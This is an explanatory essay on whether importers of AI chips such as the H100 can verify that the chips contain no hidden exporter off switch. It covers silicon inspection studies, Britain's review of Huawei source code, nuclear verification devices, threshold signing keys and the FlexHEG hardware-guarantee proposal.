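With the methods known in late 2026, an importer could rule out some hidden off switches in an AI chip, but not all. Ruter needed only one set of tests to learn that Yutong could in theory stop its bus, because engineers could trace the bus's few connections. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and its owner has neither the circuit design nor the firmware's source code.

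A wary importer wants a verifiable design limit, which is a restriction on what a chip can do to its owner that the owner can check without trusting the maker. For example, a chip might be designed so that no outside message can stop it. That limit would be verifiable only if the importer's own engineers could confirm it, and Nvidia's denial gives them no way to do so.

### Trying every possible command

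Anyone who knows the right command can prove that a chip has an off switch by sending that command once, but testing from the outside can never prove that a chip has none. A tester would have to rule out every command, date and sequence of calculations that might trigger a switch. If the trigger were a secret 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to try them all, and a longer number would make the search impossible in practice.

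Looking inside the chip is better, but even a chip with no hidden off switch contains circuits that can stop it, such as those that shut it down when it overheats or prevent it from starting with unsigned firmware. The importer has to establish that nobody outside can trigger these circuits, which is harder than looking for a part that should not be there.

Someone could add a hidden off switch at any stage, from the chip's initial design to an update years after its sale, and each stage needs a different check.

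| Stage | What someone could do | Check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design files | Draw a switch into the circuit that every chip shares | Design review | A switch that resembles ordinary power management, or a chip that differs from the files |
| Fabrication | Alter the circuit at the factory | Comparing images of the silicon with the design | Changes that the images do not show |
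| Packaging and shipping | Add or replace a part | X-rays and comparison with a trusted unit | Changes within the silicon |
| Firmware | Include a routine that halts the chip | Rebuilding the firmware from reviewed source code | A routine the reviewers overlook |
| Later updates | Add such a routine after the sale | Testing the update on an isolated network | A routine that waits for a secret message |

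Design review matters most if the importer suspects the maker itself. *Design for Assurance* (2023) describes software tools that can help reviewers. Some search for inputs likely to activate a hidden circuit, and others look for circuits that are rarely active. Emergency circuits are rarely active too, so a person still has to judge what the software finds. Chip designers also buy blocks of circuitry from other companies, so the maker may not know everything in its own chip.

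An importer can't rely on the label on a chip's package to know what is inside. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer in Singapore, recalls opening a set of memory cards that all carried the same brand and capacity and finding widely varying chips inside. He notes that ordinary X-rays show the size of a piece of silicon and the wires attached to it, but little of its transistor pattern.

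### Comparing the silicon with the drawings

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. Chips are built largely from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple logical job, so an attacker at the factory could add a cell or swap one for another. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an inspector could find such changes in real chips.

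The researchers had four chips from different manufacturing generations. Engineers name these generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for finer features. One group, the red team, made ten changes for each chip. It could not alter finished silicon, so it altered the design files, which created the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. The blue team ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design.

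| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Time to take the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found every added cell. The three changes it missed were all swapped cells on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row. Puschner said the results gave cause for "cautious optimism", according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

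That optimism is fair for small chips, but AI chips are much larger. The 28 nm images covered just under one square millimetre, while an H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph one H100, and the software would raise roughly 300,000 false alarms. Several faster microscopes would shorten the work, but the H100's features are also much finer than 28 nm. The process also destroys the chip.

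In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with better software. Their method compares the positions of tiny vertical connections in each cell, averaged over many copies to remove the effects of dust and noise. It found all the changes the red team had made, including the three that the earlier software had missed.

But the red team had chosen its swaps at random. Dorschel and colleagues looked for swaps that a more careful attacker could make, and found pairs of cells that looked the same in the images but did different, usually opposite, jobs. There were five such pairs at 28 nm, one each at 90 and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm. The 28 nm cells, the smallest, had the most pairs, but it would be rash to extend the pattern to an H100, because there were only four sets of cells and the count didn't rise steadily as they got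 smaller.

To show the danger, the researchers altered the design of a small processor. Swapping two or three look-alike cells disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs away from protected functions. They did not manufacture the altered processor, and testing its behavior might have exposed this crude version. Still, changing two cells among the millions on a chip could have serious effects and not show up in the photographs.

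Dorschel and colleagues also offer a remedy. A designer can work out in advance which cells look alike and leave them out, with little effect on the chip's size or speed. An importer could then ask for a chip made only from cells that an inspector can tell apart, which would be a modest, verifiable design limit.

AI will probably make inspection much cheaper. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) already proposed an AI vision system to find added, missing or changed cells in microscope images. Such systems could clear most of the false alarms, and AI models could read design files far faster than human reviewers. But no software can tell two cells apart from an image in which they look identical. The inspector would need another kind of image, such as one that shows the chemical treatment of the silicon, and Dorschel and colleagues expect such imaging to be costly across a whole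 chip.

Image comparison has a more basic weakness for an importer that distrusts the exporting country. Both teams assumed that the designer was honest and that any attacker was at the factory or had intercepted the design files on the way there. If Washington had persuaded Nvidia to put a switch in the design itself, the chip would match the design files, and the comparison would not reveal the switch.

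### Looking through the back of a working chip

Most inspection methods also cannot guarantee that the chip in use is the one that was inspected. The inspection may destroy the chip, so that the importer has to install a different one, or the importer may have to send the chip to a distant laboratory and trust the courier who brings it back. One very detailed X-ray method leaves the chip intact, but it needs a particle accelerator the size of a building.

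Bunnie Huang's method leaves the chip on its circuit board. Silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared through, so he shines an infrared lamp on the back of the chip and photographs the reflection from the metal just above the transistors. An ordinary digital camera works if its infrared filter is removed.

The images are much coarser than those from an electron microscope. In one of Huang's photographs, of an iPhone touchscreen chip, each pixel was about 1.67 thousandths of a millimetre wide. A pixel of that size would cover about 270 transistors on an H100. The image could not reveal a few swapped cells, but it might reveal a whole new circuit. Petrie allowed up to 40,000 transistors for each of his licence-checking circuits, and a circuit of that size would cover about 150 pixels on an H100.

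Huang suggests combining the photographs with tests that the chip runs on itself. A Trojan could fake the right answers only with extra circuitry, and if the test is complicated enough, that circuitry has to be large enough to be visible in the photographs. He calls the method promising for small security chips but has not shown that it works on anything like an H100, whose owner would first have to remove the cooling equipment.

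The owner also has to know what the chip should look like. Huang says his method works best with open-source designs, because with a closed design "we don't know what we're looking at". A photograph of an H100 would show many blocks of circuitry, and only Nvidia could say what most of them are for.

### Why 299 chips may be no better than one

An importer that has to destroy chips to inspect them can inspect only a sample. Suppose somebody has altered 1 percent of a large shipment. A chip picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being sound, so the chance that *n* chips are all sound is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip, the importer needs:

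0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The importer must therefore test 299 chips, assuming the test never misses an altered one. At $25,000 a chip, the sample would cost about $7.5 million, excluding laboratory costs. That is 3 percent of the price of a 10,000-chip data centre, which a government might accept. If the test caught only half of the altered chips it was used on, the importer would have to test 598.

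Sampling works badly against a narrow attack. If someone altered only the eight chips in one ministry's server, in a shipment of 10,000 chips, a sample of 299 would include at least one of them about a fifth of the time. The ministry would do better to choose its server at random from the shipment after delivery, so that no one could know in advance which chips to alter.

An exporter that wanted power over a whole country would have most use for a switch in the common design, because it would be in every chip. A perfect test would find such a switch in the first chip. An imperfect test that missed it once would probably miss it 299 times, because the test would have the same blind spot for each copy. The importer therefore needs a test that is more likely to detect a switch when there is one.

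Take the importer from the earlier example, who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a chip has a backdoor. If the test has sensitivity *s* and never raises a false alarm, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is:

0.05 × (1 − *s*) ÷ (0.05 × (1 − *s*) + 0.95)

| Sensitivity of the test | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.6 percent |
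| 70 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.05 percent |

A test with 10 percent sensitivity is hardly more reassuring than the maker's denial, which left the chance at 4.8 percent. Nobody knows how sensitive the test would be against a clever opponent. Puschner's blue team found 70 percent of the changes at 28 nm, but those were random. The same test would find almost nothing if an opponent used only look-alike cells, so an importer who relied on the 70 percent figure would be badly misled.

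### What Britain learned from Huawei's source code

For firmware, the importer would like to read the source code, the human-readable version that programmers write. The chip runs a binary, a separate file that software tools produce from the source, so reading the source is useful only if the importer can confirm that the binary came from it. With a reproducible build, anyone who runs the same source through the same tools gets an identical binary, so the importer can build its own copy and compare it with the maker's.

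Britain tried to do this with telecoms equipment from Huawei. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury in November 2010, belonged to Huawei, but its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cyber-security official supervised it. The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. Few importers have had such good access to a foreign maker's code.

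The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that any risks to national security from Huawei's involvement had been "sufficiently mitigated", but the board's report for 2017–18 offered "only limited assurance" of this.

One of the main reasons, according to the board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), was that after eight years the centre still could not be confident that the source code it had examined was the code running in British networks. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that engineers could not easily repeat it. Some tools produced different results from the same source, and some build machines still held leftovers from earlier builds. Huawei had supplied four products so that the centre could test whether the source and binary matched, but the tests were not finished.

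This was more a failure of Huawei's engineering than of the method. The board said a well-managed company could normally show the match routinely. Its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded that eight builds now met the standard, but found no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality during 2020. The board had also warned in 2019 that a proven match would not make the code secure. In 2018 alone, the centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, any of which might have been as useful to an attacker as a backdoor.

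The 2019 report records the British authorities' belief that the defects they had found did not result from interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) responded that the report attested that its equipment had no backdoors, but the report does not certify that. The authorities' judgement covers only known defects, not whatever might be in code the centre had not seen or could not match to a product. A chip importer should likewise expect any inspection of Nvidia's firmware to produce a list of faults and some confidence about their cause, but no certificate that a backdoor is absent.

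Outside events could also easily undermine the assurance. When the United States tightened its export rules against Huawei in May 2020, British officials worried that they could no longer vouch for some of the company's products, and advised telecoms companies to stop buying them. The centre's more recent findings are unknown because the government has not published the board's annual report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.

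Any update could add an off switch, so each one would need a new check. Britain aimed to have the centre evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, but a chip maker may issue security fixes several times a year. Between reviews, an importer could install each signed update on a few machines in an isolated network, record everything they tried to send, and set their clocks forward to trigger any routine set to start on a later date. These tests would catch a carelessly hidden routine, but not one that did nothing until it received a secret message.

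A matching binary also proves little if the chip runs something else. Attestation is the usual evidence of what a chip is running, but the circuits that produce it come from the chip's maker. The importer therefore cannot be more confident in the firmware than it is in the hardware.

### Instruments that both sides must trust

Nuclear arms-control experts have worked on a similar problem for about three decades. An inspector who wants to confirm that a warhead is real could measure its radiation, but the full measurement might reveal secrets of its design. The usual proposal is a device called an information barrier, which takes the measurement and shows only a pass or a fail. The host country must be sure the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure nobody has rigged the result.

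Alexander Glaser of Princeton said in a university article (2019) that in nuclear weapons inspections, a host that owns the weapon, builds the inspection machine and controls the room can rig the machine to show a pass whenever it likes. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reported that after almost thirty years of research there was still no widely accepted inspection device, partly because it was hard to show that the prototypes had no hidden switches.

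MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a procedure that would let both sides trust the same device:

1. Host and inspector design it together and allow no "black boxes", meaning parts that either side does not fully understand.
2. The host examines several identical copies and approves them all.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
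4. The inspector's laboratory takes the second copy apart and checks it against the agreed design.
5. The two sides test the first copy together, and then use it.

Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because whoever has it alone could tamper with it. Choosing a copy at random helps because the host doesn't learn in time which one the inspector will take apart, so rigging any of them is risky.

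An importer could easily copy the random choice by picking chips from a delivery to examine in its own laboratory. Joint design is much harder to copy. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed, that either can veto the device, and that each will take a turn as host and as inspector. Malaysia does not sell AI chips to the United States, so it cannot offer to be inspected in return, and it can veto a chip only by going without it.

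Even willing partners have found this slow. Norway and Britain began building an information barrier together in 2007. Their account, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), records that experts at their 2011 workshop agreed that major development was still needed before all parties could trust such equipment. The two countries tested the barrier on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012.

Recent designs have tried to make warhead-verification devices simple enough to inspect completely. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around a processor from the 1970s. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with no digital chips. It consists of about 500 common parts, such as resistors and transistors, each big enough for an inspector to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of the parts carry sensitive signals. In tests, the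 device could tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake warhead.

Kowitt and colleagues took this approach because, they write, inspectors cannot currently confirm that a chip with millions of transistors contains no undeclared logic. An H100 has tens of thousands of times as many transistors as a chip with a few million, and they are smaller. Kowitt and colleagues also admit that someone could still slip a false part into the group's own device at the factory or in transit, and that they have not worked out a procedure for certifying the device.

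Nobody can build an AI chip out of 500 resistors and transistors, but a maker could put the controls that matter into a small separate part and let the importer inspect that part thoroughly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar design, with an open-source processor guarding each AI chip. Inspection would show what the small part could do, but not that the main chip had no off switch of its own, unless the small part also stood between the main chip and every outside signal.

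### Who would be allowed to look

A chip maker could object that these checks would expose its trade secrets. Nvidia's designs are among the most valuable in the world, and an inspector who can search them for an off switch can also learn what makes the chips fast. The factory has secrets too, including its library of standard cells.

The Huawei centre shows that a maker can sometimes accept the risk. In 2018 Huawei's headquarters approved the centre's new building as suitable for holding all of Huawei's source code, and the British government approved the building's security. The most sensitive work could take place only inside it. Nvidia could offer a similar arrangement to a group of importers, in which inspectors read the design on Nvidia's premises and take away only their conclusions.

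Inspectors may not need to see the complete design. Puschner and colleagues published their images with a reduced version of the design files, which was enough for other researchers to repeat the comparison. A maker could similarly disclose only which type of cell belongs where on the chip, though this would still reveal a lot about the design.

An independent laboratory could examine everything and publish only a verdict. The importer would have to trust the laboratory instead of the maker, which is an improvement only if the exporting country has no influence over the laboratory. Importers could reduce that risk by each sending their own engineer there.

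Nvidia also has less reason to agree than Huawei had. Huawei opened its code to inspection because it wanted to keep selling to a suspicious customer that had other suppliers. Demand for Nvidia's chips far exceeds supply, and few of its buyers could go elsewhere. A large group of importing countries might be able to make inspection a condition of purchase, though a single country could not.

A chipmaker would probably also need a US export licence to show Chinese engineers the design of an advanced American chip. Chinese laboratories can still take apart the chips they already own. By comparing many copies, they could find a chip that someone had altered on its way to China. Without the design, they would find it much harder to recognise a switch that was in every copy.

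## Designs that take the off switch out of the exporter's sole control

An inspection shows at best what a chip does when it is inspected, and whoever can sign its firmware or withhold its licences can change that later. For AI chips this is normally the maker, which must obey the exporting country's law. Several designs would take some of this power away from the maker.

After delivery, the exporter state might change its law, give the maker a secret order, hide a shut-off in an ordinary update, or refuse to sell the next generation of chips. No chip design can prevent a refusal to sell, but some give the importer real protection against the other three risks. Several of these designs also help smugglers, because a chip that nobody can shut off in Kuala Lumpur will also keep running if it is smuggled to Shenzhen.

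### Reporting without control

The mildest limit on the exporter's control is to separate location reporting from everything that runs the chip. A small circuit would hold the identity key, sign a random number sent by the landmark server and return the result. If no wire connected this circuit to the chip's power supply, clock or firmware loader, nobody could use the circuit to stop the chip, even by loading new software onto it later.

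A separate location-check circuit would be the easiest to inspect, but a smuggler could leave it in Singapore and ship the rest of the hardware to Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of the chip's private key as the main security problem for this kind of location check, and a detachable circuit would let a thief take the key without having to extract it. The circuit therefore has to be on the main chip, where it is harder to inspect, or sealed in a case with it. Either way, the main chip still accepts firmware from its maker.

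The circuit could also reveal less than an ordinary ping. Petrie and colleagues describe a chip that measures its own distance from a landmark server without identifying itself, then signs only a statement that it is in an allowed area. Alternatively, the chip could delay its replies as long as possible while still confirming that it is in the right country. The exporter would lose little, since export rules are mostly about countries.

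CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker has such a conflict because any smuggled chip it finds is one it sold. The importer would benefit too, because the US government could no longer get the location records through a secret order to Nvidia. But BIS could withdraw the operator's certificate, and if the operator were American, the US government could order it to hand over the records. An operator in another country would reassure importers more.

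Under geofencing, the operator of the landmark servers could also stop a chip by not answering its pings. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the pings anonymous, so that the operator cannot single out one owner's chips, and having chips accept landmark servers run by several states. The exporter would then have to trust those states not to vouch for smuggled chips.

### Firmware the owner can refuse or freeze

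A chip could require both its maker and its owner to sign each firmware update. Nobody could then install firmware without the owner's approval, even with network access to the machine. The owner might still sign a security patch without noticing that it contains a shut-off.

An owner who refuses all further firmware updates avoids that risk but leaves security faults unfixed. The exporter also cannot make owners repair a fault in the location check. Attestation would at least show which firmware version each chip was running, so the exporter could refuse to sell more chips to owners who fell behind.

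An importer could permanently disable the off switch in its chips by blowing a fuse, which is a connection that a surge of current breaks for good. Once the chips had passed their acceptance tests, the importer's engineers would blow the fuse that connects each chip's shut-off circuit. Nobody could then reconnect the circuit, even if a new law or secret order required it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a related method for destroying a chip if someone tampers with it. They would scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip, each of which starts out disconnected and is permanently joined by a high voltage.

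The fuse has to cut the circuit directly, because if the firmware reads the fuse and decides what to do, new firmware could ignore it. Cutting one circuit also wouldn't prevent a later update from including a halt instruction, so a cautious owner would need to blow another fuse that stopped the chip from accepting updates. Petrie and Aarne, discussing a similar case, warn that if part of the firmware can never change, nobody can patch it.

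### Licences for the life of the chip

An exporter that requires expiring licences could supply enough of them at delivery to last the chip's lifetime. In Petrie's firmware design for offline licensing, about a hundred 18-day licences would cover five years. The owner would keep the files, so the chip would keep working even if the exporter later refused to issue more. An update could still make the chip reject the old licences, so the owner would also have to be free to refuse updates.

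A smuggler who bought the chips would get the licences with them. The exporter could limit the damage by supplying a smaller reserve of licences, say 12 months' worth, and topping it up every month. An honest owner would then always have at least 11 months' warning of a shut-off. A smuggled chip would run for up to 12 months after the exporter noticed it was missing. If the exporter noticed in the chip's first week, the smuggler would lose about four of its five working years.

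Giving the importer an extra month of warning also gives the smuggler an extra month of use. Better engineering cannot remove that conflict while both hold the same kind of licence, so the two governments would have to negotiate the number of months.

The exporter could sign all of a chip's licences at the start and give them to an escrow agent, a neutral party that would release the next batch each time the chip passed a location check. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would stop receiving licences, but an honest owner would keep receiving them even if the US government later wanted to stop them. This arrangement works only if the US government cannot control the agent.

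### Five shares of one key

A threshold signature divides the power to sign among several holders, so that a minimum number of them must take part. For example, the toy RSA key from earlier, whose private number is 7, could be split into five shares, any three of which would be enough to sign.

The curve 7 + *x* + *x*<sup>2</sup> has a height of 7 at *x* = 0. Its heights at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 9, 13, 19, 27 and 37, which are the five shares. The exporter gets 9 and 13, the importer gets 19 and 27, and a third party gets 37.

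Three points fix a curve of this type, so any three shares lead back to the private number. With the exporter's two shares and the importer's 19, the sum is:

3 × 9 − 3 × 13 + 19 = 7

Other sets of three need different multipliers. Two points fit endlessly many such curves, so two shares are not enough.

The holders never have to combine their shares. Each one uses its share to make a partial signature on the firmware's fingerprint, and anyone can combine three partial signatures into the ordinary signature, which was 16 in the earlier example. The chip checks it with the same public key as before. Petrie and Aarne propose a simpler version with the same voting, in which the chip stores a list of approved signers and counts their separate signatures.

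With only two shares, the exporter cannot sign an update that disables the chips unless the third party or the importer contributes a share. The importer and the third party can block the update by both refusing. Any two of the three parties can approve or block an update, but none can do either alone.

The chip applies the same rule to security patches. Suppose Nvidia finds a serious fault and the exporter signs the patch, but the importer suspects a trick and refuses to sign. If the third party sides with the importer and asks for a month to read the code, the fault stays unpatched for that month. With the third party's help, the exporter could also block a patch the importer wanted, and might hold out for a concession.

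If the chip also needs licences, the exporter can stop it by not signing, so the number of signatures matters in a different way. The table assumes the same five shares.

| Shares needed to sign | To add a shut-off by update, the exporter needs | To stop chips by refusing licences, the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Nobody else | The importer's agreement |
| Three | The third party or the importer | The third party or the importer |
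| Four | The importer's agreement | Nobody else |

An importer should therefore want updates to require many shares and licences to require few. Petrie and Aarne allow the required number to vary by decision. But if two shares were enough for a licence, the importer's government could license its own chips indefinitely. The exporter could still shut off chips smuggled without that government's knowledge, but not chips that the government had helped to smuggle.

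The three-share version depends on the third party being independent. A neutral location doesn't guarantee that, since the CIA owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company. The holders also need to create the shares jointly, because a maker that generated the key and then split it could keep a copy. Petrie says his scattered off-switches could require several independent entities to approve a chip's use. But he says outsiders would have to investigate the design, the manufacturing and how the keys got into the chip before they could trust it.

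An update can change the list of signers, so one bad approval could give the exporter sole control from then on. Changes to the list should therefore require more signatures than any other update. An AI chip also comes with several other components, often from other makers, that run their own firmware and are not affected by splitting the chip's key.

### The FlexHEG proposal

The most ambitious attempt to share control of AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the concept. An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), already included the requirement that nobody could defeat the mechanism without permanently disabling the device. In April 2025 Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues set out the idea in three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency.

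FlexHEG was designed for agreements between rival powers, not for export sales. For instance, two states might each promise to limit how much computing they use to train a model, but neither would let the other's inspectors see its work, and there would be no outsider they both trusted. A device attached to each chip would check compliance instead. It would mainly restrict the chip's owner, though the same parts could also restrict the exporter.

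One of the device's two parts, the guarantee processor, is a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It can record what the chip does, sign statements about it and block some kinds of work if its rules require it. In one version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions must pass through the processor. An interlock that the importer had inspected could filter out unexplained messages before they reached the AI chip. But it could not stop a timer already inside the chip, and it might not recognise a trigger hidden in ordinary data.

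The other part is a tamper-proof enclosure around both chips. It might contain a mesh of fine wires whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. When its sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure wipes the secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip with a voltage surge or, in an experimental version, by igniting nanothermite, a material that burns with intense heat.

An importer might well see a tamper response that disables the chip as another off switch. Petrie and colleagues would keep this response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A false alarm could still ruin an honest owner's chip. An enclosure that only showed evidence of tampering would avoid this risk, and would be enough if inspectors could visit.

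#### Who sets the rules

The power to set a FlexHEG's rules could belong to the chip's owner alone, to a group of states, or to some arrangement in between. If only the owner has that power, the owner can use the device to prove claims to others but can always decline to do so.

If states share control of the off switch, they need a way to make chip owners install new rules. Under the basic plan in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, every approving state must sign each new version of the firmware, which then lasts for perhaps three months. A chip that has not received a new version by then locks down. The states would in effect jointly hold an expiring licence, and a dispute among them could stop every chip. To prevent this, the plan lets a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the old version. This is close to the arrangement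 that would suit an importer, in which updates need many approvals and licences need few.

But the approvers would be major powers or blocs. The report suggests that smaller states could act together as one approver, so Malaysia would have a say in a bloc's decisions rather than hold two shares out of five.

A minimum set of rights could protect an importing country better. Under what the reports call a baseline ruleset, a chip whose licence had lapsed could still do small-scale work or run approved models, which might keep a hospital's systems running during a dispute. Dalrymple's original idea went further by permanently limiting what future rules could demand. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not include such limits, because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely in code, then put the definitions in a layer of firmware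 that nobody could ever correct.

They think the closest practical substitute is a device that only verifies claims and has no forced updates, though it could also let owners bind themselves to rules for a fixed time. Importers also have the most reason to accept this version of FlexHEG.

#### Why the design has to be open

Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, because a device can replace a trusted inspector only if each side can check it. The guarantee processor is small and need not be fast, so its maker could publish the design without revealing what makes the AI chip valuable. Nvidia's trade secrets would therefore be much less of an obstacle than they would be to inspecting the main chip.

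A published design can still contain a subtle weakness. *International Security Applications* cites speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards. It recommends that experts from all sides review the reason for each design choice, and says that very suspicious states may insist on designing the device together from scratch.

States that could not manage even that might each supply a processor and require the outputs to match, so that neither side's backdoor would work alone. But if a mismatch locks the chip, either side could stop it by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors that decide by a two-thirds vote, so that no single processor could lock the chip this way.

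#### How far it has got

FlexHEG is still mostly a design. The 2025 reports mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, which is a small part of the full system. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly shown a complete device. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani still listed licensing and monitoring of the links between chips as proposals.

Estimates of how long this would take have been fairly hopeful. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expected that special-purpose verification hardware in data centres could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale use by 2027 and proposed a project costing $10 million to $100 million. They estimated two to four years if the parts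 proved easy to add to existing machines. If chip makers had to build the parts in, the new chips could take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a maker started to displace the old ones in leading AI work.

The enclosure may be the hardest part. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for security hardware, and they judged that a state could probably break into even the best ones. An AI chip is also harder to seal than a small security chip because it produces so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for one B200. Importers ordering chips in 2026 cannot count on getting the full system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that it will appear mainly in new chips, while older ones run for years with few or no guarantees.

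### What reassurance costs the exporter

The table shows whether each design would protect chips the importer already has, and what it would do to enforcement against smuggling.

| Design | Change in the exporter's law | Secret order to the maker | Hidden update | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting circuit with no path to the controls | Only against misuse of that circuit | Same | No | None, if nobody can detach it |
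| Landmark servers run by a third party | No, if BIS certifies the operator | Protects location records only | No | None |
| Frozen firmware | Yes, unless the chip needs licences | Yes, for anything not already in the chip | Yes | Faults in the location check stay open |
| Fuse that cuts the shut-off circuit | Yes, for that circuit | Yes, for that circuit | Only with frozen firmware | Smuggled chips keep running |
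| Licences for the chip's whole life | Yes, if the owner can refuse updates | Same | No | Smuggled chips keep running |
| Three-of-five signing key | Yes, if the third party is independent | Same | Only if the signers find it | Exporter needs another party to fix the location check |
| FlexHEG with shared rule-setting | Depends on who signs | Same | Open code makes it easier to find | Little, if the rules keep location checks |

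The exporter would give up almost nothing by offering the first two designs, because a smuggled chip would still fail its location check, which never included a shut-off. Sharing the update key would give up somewhat more, because the exporter could no longer repair the check by itself. That would help a smuggler only if someone found a fault in the check and the other key holders blocked the repair.

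Ansari notes that an exporter could withhold the licence signal from chips diverted to a forbidden country. With fuses or lifetime licences, an exporter that gives up this power over honest importers also loses it over smugglers, and would have to rely on inspectors, prosecutors and refusals to sell. That would be a real loss, although the United States does not currently have this power.

Dorsey objects that Nvidia's location service was optional for customers, and wants a compulsory standard. An exporter could satisfy both her and a cautious importer by making location reporting compulsory and leaving out the off switch. If the owner also blocked firmware updates, the exporter could not update the reporting later, so it would need to be confident that the reporting worked properly on the day of sale.

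An exporter can undo many of these protections by threatening to withhold the next generation of chips. Washington could tell an importer to accept a new update or go without new chips, and an owner who had only declined updates might give in. An owner who had blown the fuse could not restore the shut-off even under pressure, so Washington would gain nothing by demanding it. Importers therefore have a reason to prefer limits that nobody can reverse, even though some of them leave faults unpatched.

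Only an agreement about supply, or another supplier, would deal with an exporter's refusal to provide chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of the most powerful AI models. Importers would know the conditions before building a data centre, but the countries that make the chips would still decide whether to honour the agreement.
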